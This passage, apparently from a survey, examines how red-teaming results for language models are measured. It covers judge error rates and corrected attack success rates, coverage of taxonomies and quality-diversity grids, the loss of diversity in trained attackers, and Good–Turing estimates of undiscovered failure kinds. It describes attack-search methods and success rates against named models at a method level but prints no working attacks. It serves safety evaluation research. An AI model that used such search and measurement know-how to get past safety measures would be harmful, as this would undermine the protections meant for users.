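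Most participants still trusted people more than programs, and eight of the 22 used some human evaluation. P8 applied a program, then rules, and then had people read the results. P22 paid online workers to check whether an automatic classifier's labels were believable, but worried that anonymous workers might rush. Most participants had no particular criteria for choosing annotators, although the choice of annotator can change the success rate, as the STAR study found for hate speech.

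People could not have read all two million chats in P3, but they can estimate a judge's error rates by checking a sample. The volume of material is therefore a weaker objection to human checking than it seems.

### Proof that a failure exists

People who treat red teaming as exploration can reply that they don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can provide an "existence proof", an example of behaviour that nobody knew the system could produce. If one tester gets the shop's chatbot to reveal a customer's address, the shop has a problem whatever the ASR is. Someone can read the reply, confirm that the address is real, and start looking for the cause.

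Having a person check the flagged replies greatly reduces the damage from false alarms, because the person can discard them, but it does not recover the successes that the judge missed. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, someone who checked only the replies flagged by Llama Guard 3 would have read 65 replies instead of 1,040 and found 45 of the 48 labelled successes. With OpenAI Moderation, they would have read 58 replies and found 13 of the successes.

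*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of a judge's flags are correct and its errors are independent, one flagged reply has a 50% chance of being a real failure, and five have a 97% chance of including at least one. If someone has time to read the first flagged reply, that is more reliable.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a chatbot can reveal an address, but showing that a new attack works better than an old one, or that retraining has made the chatbot safer, requires comparing success rates.

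### Correcting the rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the shop, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends making this correction, estimating the error rates from a human-labelled sample, and reporting a confidence interval for the result.

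*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly when the judge barely separates failures from harmless replies. The denominator, TPR minus FPR, is then small and magnifies any error in the estimated rates. OpenAI Moderation had a TPR of 27% and an FPR of 4.5% on the GCG replies, and with these values the formula recovers the true success rate of 4.6%. If the team had overestimated the FPR by one percentage point, the corrected rate would have been 0.2%. The same error with Llama Guard 3 would have given 3.6%.

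Correcting a success rate with the judge's error rates on another model can make it less accurate. Suppose a team measured the HarmBench classifier's errors on Llama-2 and used them to correct the 1.9% attack success rate the classifier gave for Llama-3. The corrected rate would be 0.9%, even further from the 5.0% based on human labels. The team needs human labels for each target model, and probably for each attack.

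### What to publish

Chouldechova and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues make similar recommendations about reporting. Taken together, they would have papers publish:

- the definition of success, including whether following a harmful instruction is enough or the reply must be able to cause harm
- the number of attempts for each request, how many must succeed, and how the researchers chose the reply that counts
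- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff
- the judge's misses and false alarms against human labels, separately for each target and attack, with a note on the annotators' relevant knowledge
- results from a second judge when the paper compares models or attacks

Researchers should also keep every reply and the judge's verdict on it. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyze. With full records, others can recalculate the attack success rate for one try or for fifty, or apply a different judge.

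The human labels must include replies that the judge did not flag, or nobody can estimate how many insults it missed. The shop could label a random 100 of its 180 flagged replies and a random 100 of the 820 unflagged ones. If 50 of the flagged sample and one of the unflagged sample were insults, the estimated true rate would be 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.01, or 9.8%. Misses are harder to estimate because the unflagged replies contain only ten insults, and a sample of 100 would have about a 27% chance of including none. The shop should therefore use any further labelling on unflagged replies.

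Two teams may disagree about whether an absurd fake news story counts as a successful attack. If they have the same saved replies, each can label them by its own definition, and they can publish both success rates.

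## What coverage and diversity figures can show

Even a perfect judge only sorts the replies that a test produces. If all 180 replies that the shop's judge flagged came from complaints about late parcels, the attack success rate (ASR) of 18% would not show this. A coverage figure might show it, but its meaning depends on what it is a percentage of.

### Categories in a taxonomy

Coverage is simplest to measure against a list of categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports how many of its six threat categories a search activates, so one validated failure in each would give full coverage.

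The coverage figure also depends on how finely the taxonomy is divided. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) used a three-level taxonomy of prompt-injection techniques, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. They counted an entry as covered once an attack of that type had succeeded. Against Qwen3.6-35B, their method covered all six classes and more than 90%, but not all, of the techniques.

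Percentage increases can look large when they are based on small counts. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the paper reports class coverage 25% to 400% higher than that of three other methods. There are only six classes, so these figures are consistent with the new method covering five classes, the best of the others covering four and the weakest covering one.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The researchers crossed four attacker goals with six techniques to make 24 cells, then sorted 507 types of attack into them. HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents together cover only six cells, or 25%, but those six contain about 80% of the attack types. The 25% figure gives a cell with one type of attack the same weight as a cell with 125. Iyer and colleagues prefer it because the 80% figure gives most weight to whatever researchers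 have studied most.

Neither figure measures the share of attack types that the benchmarks try. Four of the six cells contain 364 attack types, but HarmBench, the only one of the three benchmarks that covers those cells, has 18 attack methods.

Iyer and colleagues also wrongly state that splitting rows or columns can only lower the 25%. If someone split the row for bypassing safety training into two kinds of harm, and HarmBench covered both in the same four columns, the benchmarks would cover ten of 30 cells, or 33%.

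A taxonomy also leaves out whatever its makers did not think of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted safety benchmarks by whether the risk each one tests is known and whether it is understood. It counted 170 benchmarks for known and understood risks and two for risks that are neither. Covering every risk in the first group would reveal little about risks outside it.

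### Cells in a grid

Studies that use quality-diversity search report the share of grid cells that hold a prompt. The grid in *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) has two axes. One is how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor, and the other is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, and the researchers divided each axis into 25 steps, giving 625 cells.

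The search ran for 15,000 rounds against each of three models. Two judges scored each reply for ten kinds of harm, and the highest score became the reply's "alignment deviation". A cell counted as a failure if this score was above 0.5.

| Target | Cells filled | Coverage | Failing cells | Failing cells as a share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63% | 370 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36% | 146 | 23% |
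| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72% | 0 | 0% |

The search achieved its highest coverage on GPT-5-Mini, where it found no failures. This is possible because the axes describe the prompt, so a prompt fills its cell however the model replies.

Ranking search methods by coverage can also favor one that finds failures in fewer cells. Against GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises its attacks, filled 395 cells and found failures in 73 of them. The grid search filled only 227 but found failures in 146.

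An empty cell might be safe, or the search might never have reached it, and the difference matters to a developer. Munshi and colleagues, for example, describe the region of highly indirect requests to GPT-OSS-20B as "largely unexplored or safe".

The number of cells counted as failures depends on the score cutoff. GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, at least 70% of its filled cells would have counted as failures. Every method tried on this model reached a maximum of exactly 0.50, which may reflect how the judges score refusals as well as how safe the model is.

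One entry in the comparison of methods cannot be right. Against Llama-3-8B, an attack called GCG had 173 failing cells but a coverage of only 45 cells (7.2%), so it had more failing cells than it covered.

Coverage also depends on the cell size the researchers choose. On Llama-3-8B, random prompting filled 33 of the 625 cells, or 5%. With five steps per axis instead of 25, the grid would have had 25 cells, and the same prompts would have filled between 8% and 100% of them, depending on how they were spread.

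### The worst cell that remains

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin prove that a limit on the harm of the worst remaining failure cannot be calculated from a coverage percentage alone. Even if a developer has found and repaired failures in 96% of a grid, the untested 4% may include the most harmful cell. Their study concerns models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution, not chatbots, but the argument applies to any grid.

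They distinguish three kinds of coverage. *Visitation coverage* is the share of cells in which the search has tried something, and *exploit coverage* is the share in which it has found a failure. *Robustness coverage* is the share in which, after repairs, there is a guarantee that no failure exceeds a stated severity. Munshi and colleagues' coverage figure is visitation coverage, and their share of failing cells in the grid is close to exploit coverage. Neither figure measures robustness coverage, because a search that finds no failure in a cell may have missed one.

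Shihab and Afrin illustrated the proof with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance. The worst cell started with a severity of 1, and a simulated repair lowered the severity to 0.0167 in each cell that the search had found.

| Share of cells repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

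Between 55% and 82%, the search repaired more than 150 cells without reaching the worst one.

Robustness coverage limits the average severity. With 96% of the cells repaired, the average is at most 0.96 × 0.0167 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04. That may be enough for a shop whose worst outcome is a rude reply, but not for one whose chatbot has access to addresses. The calculation assumes that repairing one cell makes no other cell worse, which is doubtful for a neural network. The full theorem has an extra term for these side effects.

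To limit the worst case, a team would need to know how far any possible attack can be from the nearest one it has tested, and how quickly harm can rise over that distance. Suppose no tested reply scores above 0.1 for harm after repairs, no possible prompt is further than 0.2 from a tested one, and the score can rise by at most 2 for each unit of distance. Then no reply can score above 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. Nobody knows either of the last two numbers for chatbots. Munshi and colleagues found that small changes in framing could flip GPT-OSS-20B between safe and harmful replies. If scores can jump like that, the upper limit is too high to be useful.

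A cell with a known failure may also contain much worse ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had not found all the failures that technique could produce.

### All possible prompts

Testing can cover only a negligible fraction of all possible prompts. In the earlier example of 10<sup>80</sup> twenty-word strings, a billion tests would cover one in 10<sup>71</sup>.

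A share of all strings would be a poor measure even if it were larger, because it would give "Where is my parcel?" the same weight as twenty random words. A more useful measure is the share of prompts from a given source, such as the shop's customers, that belong to kinds the testers have already seen. Testers can estimate this share with a method that software engineers borrowed from ecology.

### Full coverage with less diversity

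Coverage can be complete while the attacks become more alike. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava trained one language model to attack another, rewarding it for success but not for variety. After every two updates to the attacker, Tava trained the target to resist it. Tava ran the experiment three times and tested the attacker on 26 harmful requests from AdvBench that it had not trained on. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each request.

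The measure is *attack diversity retention*. For each request, Tava calculated the average embedding distance between every two valid attacks, then added up these averages and divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last training checkpoint, which gives a retention of 0.60. Tava drew a further set of attacks for each of the final checks:

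| Run | Retention, with 95% interval | Retention for attacks of similar length | First attempts that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

The success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the spread of the attacks fell by 37% to 39%. Coverage, defined here as the share of requests for which the attacker wrote valid attacks, was 100% in every run and so did not reflect the fall in spread. A stricter definition, the share of requests for which at least one of eight attacks succeeded, would not have reflected it either, because that share rose from 15–23% to 100%.

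Part of the loss may come from the length of the attacks, which grew in all three runs. Even before training, longer attacks were closer together in the embedding space. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. Tava added this comparison after designing the study, and in two of the runs nearly all the trained attacks fell into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

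The panel is also small. It has 26 requests, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of a success rate. The comparison of distances uses only 25, because the untrained attacker produced too few valid attacks for one request. Tava had set aside 380 other requests for a final test but did not use them.

More seriously, Tava decided when to stop after seeing results. Diversity had to fall clearly below 0.75 to count as reduced. No run met this criterion at the checks a third and two-thirds of the way through, although one missed it by only 0.004. Diversity fluctuated between checkpoints, and in two runs it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66. Tava ended training once the latest checkpoints in all three runs had met the criterion. The final attacks were generated after that decision, but they came from the same attackers and requests, and many repeated earlier texts. The stopping point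 probably doesn't explain a drop this large, though it could have affected the exact size. Without a comparison group, the experiment also can't show whether the reward, the defender's training or some other setting caused the drop.

Attackers with the same diversity score can behave differently. Tava's program sorted successful attacks into seven families, such as role play and fictional or hypothetical framing. At the end of training, fictional or hypothetical framing made up 79% of the successes in the first run but 32% in the third, which also used three other families heavily. Both runs had a retention of 0.63.

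### Varied topics and varied methods

Tava compared attacks on the same request. Many studies instead compare all of an attacker's prompts at once, so most of the measured diversity may come from the list of requests. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, with one embedding model, two prompts with the same request and the same strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. An attacker that uses the same story for a hundred different requests would therefore look varied by this measure.

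Song and colleagues removed the information about the request from the embeddings and measured again. On AdvBench, the average distance for the attacker ADV-LLM dropped from 0.305 to 0.004, so nearly all its apparent variety had come from the requests. For another attacker, TROJail, it dropped only from 0.393 to 0.340.

Diversity matters partly because developers train models on the attacks that red teaming finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers added generated attacks, clustered around two templates, to a model's safety training. Afterwards, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. Shihab and Afrin found less benefit from variety. Their reward model became more robust when they retrained it on the failures in their archive, but they attribute this to training on attacks at all rather than to the archive's diversity.

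### The chance of a new kind of failure

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count insects in a rainforest. They cannot catch every insect, but they can estimate from their catch how much they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and each kind of behaviour, such as a path through the code, to a species.

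The method rests on an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to their work on the Enigma cipher. If *n* is the number of tests and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f<sub>1</sub> / n

Suppose the shop's 1,000 tests produced 100 insults of 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds occurred once. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of insult is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

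This is because, if the 1,000 tests were shuffled, the last one would be a discovery only if none of the other 999 was of the same kind. Exactly 12 tests are the only one of their kind, so the chance that one of them comes last is 12 in 1,000. The next test the shop runs should have about the same chance of being a discovery.

The same 12 kinds look more worrying as a share of failures. Twelve of the 100 insults were the only ones of their kind, so about 12% of the chatbot's future insults would be of kinds the shop has not seen.

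The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds are left or how bad they are. The 1.2% could consist of 12 kinds that each turn up once in 1,000 tests, or of 1,200 kinds that each turn up once in 100,000.

If no kind occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical rule of thumb for a similar case. If *n* tests, with *n* fixed in advance, reveal nothing new, then with 95% confidence the chance that another test would reveal something new is below 3/*n*. For 300 tests the limit is 1%, because if the chance were 1% or more, 300 tests would reveal nothing new at most 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05).

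### Where the tests come from

The calculation assumes that every test comes independently from the same source. Most red teaming searches don't meet this condition because they are designed to use earlier results to choose the next prompt.

The estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose an attacker trained for success spends 900 of its 1,000 tests on variants of one complaint, and the other 100 produce three kinds of insult that occur once each. The estimate is 0.3% (3 of 1,000), but only because the attacker stopped exploring. A search that rewards novelty avoids repetition, so many kinds would occur only once, and the estimate could stay high even after the search had found nearly everything. If an archive keeps one prompt per cell and each cell counts as a kind, every kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is always 100%. To calculate the estimate, a team therefore needs the full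 log of tests, including those the search discarded.

Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, a fuzzer that also adapts, by running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The errors shrank as the tests accumulated. This is encouraging, but a language model in training may change its behaviour much more than AFL does, and Tava's attackers were still changing when training stopped.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting a correction from ecology. When ecologists search more thoroughly wherever they have found something, they weight each observation by one divided by its chance of entering the sample. Applying this correction to red teaming would require the probability that the whole search produced a given prompt. That is much harder to calculate than the probability an attacking model assigns to each prompt it writes.

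A simpler solution is to stop training the attacker and draw a fresh batch of prompts from it with fixed instructions. The estimate is then valid for that attacker and that version of the chatbot, but it doesn't necessarily apply to customers.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes this point about software in general. A fuzzer's tests show how often the fuzzer would encounter something new. To learn how often users would, a company has to count the defects that a sample of users encountered. If the shop's 1,000 tests had been ordinary customer conversations, and it had 2,000 conversations a day, about 24 customers a day would encounter a kind of insult the shop had not seen.

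They call *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* an upper bound because it slightly overstates the true chance on average, but it can be too low for a particular sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 users, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, yet the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. They tested the method only on simulated data.

The estimate also applies only to the current version of the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot crashes whenever a customer mentions a refund. Every tester who asks for one sees the same crash, which hides any insults the chatbot would have produced later in that conversation. Once the shop fixes the crash, customers can encounter those insults, so the shop has to start counting again.

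### When two failures are the same kind

The second condition is a rule for deciding whether two failures are of the same kind. A fuzzer can record which path an input takes through a program. Nothing comparable exists for insults, so someone has to write the rule, and the result can depend almost entirely on it. The shop's 100 insults could give any of these estimates:

| Rule for "the same kind" | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next test reveals a new kind |
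|---|---|---|---|
| Same target, such as age or accent | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Same target and same subject of complaint | 30 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Same wording | 100 | 100 | 10% |

With the first rule the search looks finished. With the last, every insult is a discovery, and the estimate simply equals the failure rate.

Data on real failures show the same pattern. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs in which several language models worked together into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 failures covered all the broad and narrower categories but only 81% of the detailed labels. Covering 99% of the labels took 2,000 failures.

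Sorting attacks into kinds is itself a classification task, and annotators disagree. Two annotators who assigned attacks to the individual types in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy agreed with a kappa of 0.70. GCG appears under 29 different names in 376 papers, so someone counting names would count it as 29 attacks. Such mistakes can distort the estimate badly because it depends on the number of kinds seen only once. If annotators wrongly gave ten of the shop's common insults each its own category, that number would rise from 12 to 22 and the estimate from 1.2% to 2.2%.

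Researchers who see red teaming as exploration therefore still need a taxonomy to say how much remains unexplored, though they can write it after the search, as Casper and colleagues did with their labels.

### Use with language models so far

No red teaming study appears to have estimated the chance of a new kind of failure in this way. Researchers have applied related methods to other questions about language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how much a model knows beyond what its answers have shown, for example how many theorems it knows. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) applies several such estimates to the different meanings found in a model's 15 answers to the same question.

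The closest use in red teaming is by Song and colleagues, who borrowed *rarefaction*, a method ecologists use to compare samples of different sizes. A team that finds more failures will usually find more kinds of failure, just as a larger catch usually contains more species. Suppose one team found 500 insults of 20 kinds and another found 100 insults of 12 kinds. Ten of the first team's kinds occurred once each, and the other ten about 49 times each. A random sample of 100 of its insults would almost certainly include all ten common kinds and, on average, two of the rare ones, for a total of about 12 kinds, the same number the second team found in its 100.

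Song and colleagues put each method's successful attacks in random order 80 times and counted how many of 397 strategies had appeared after each attack. At the same number of successes, their attacker had used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as an earlier attacker, SEMA, depending on the target. This comparison doesn't estimate what both attackers missed.

Such curves are still rare. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published taxonomies of language model errors give only a final count, for example 15 to 20 categories from about 300,000 errors in mathematics. That doesn't show whether the last category appeared after 1,000 errors or after 299,000. The paper calls for drawing repeated samples of failures and plotting the number of categories against sample size. The study of failures among cooperating models did this a few months later.

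### Making coverage claims comparable

Two coverage figures are comparable only if they have the same denominator and count the same things as covered. The word already has several meanings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "union coverage" as the share of a fixed set of prompts that any tested variant of an attack can break, which is close to what others would call a best-of-many ASR. A reader could compare two claims if the papers published:

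- the full list of categories or cells, with its version, and the counts as well as the percentage
- whether a category counts as covered when a test has sent a prompt, when a prompt has succeeded, or when someone has checked a repair
- the number of tests, and the curve of kinds found against failures found
- diversity among attacks on the same request, with the attacks' lengths
- the number of kinds that occurred once, the rule for sorting them and the agreement between the people who applied it

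One drawback of a shared list is that researchers can train an attacker to fill it, as Wang and colleagues did with their grid. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by using one list of strategies for training and another for evaluation.

Teams could also divide their tests between searching and measuring. With 10,000 queries, the shop might use 8,000 for an adaptive search, which is better at finding rare failures, and 2,000 for prompts drawn at random from a fixed source. It would base its estimate only on the random prompts. If two teams each drew 2,000 prompts from the same source and sorted the failures by the same rule, their estimates would be directly comparable.

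The shop can check such an estimate by continuing to test. If the estimate is 1.2% after 1,000 tests from a fixed source, the next 1,000 should reveal at most about 12 new kinds of failure, because each discovery leaves fewer to find. If they reveal 40, the source has probably changed, or the people sorting the failures have started applying the rule differently.
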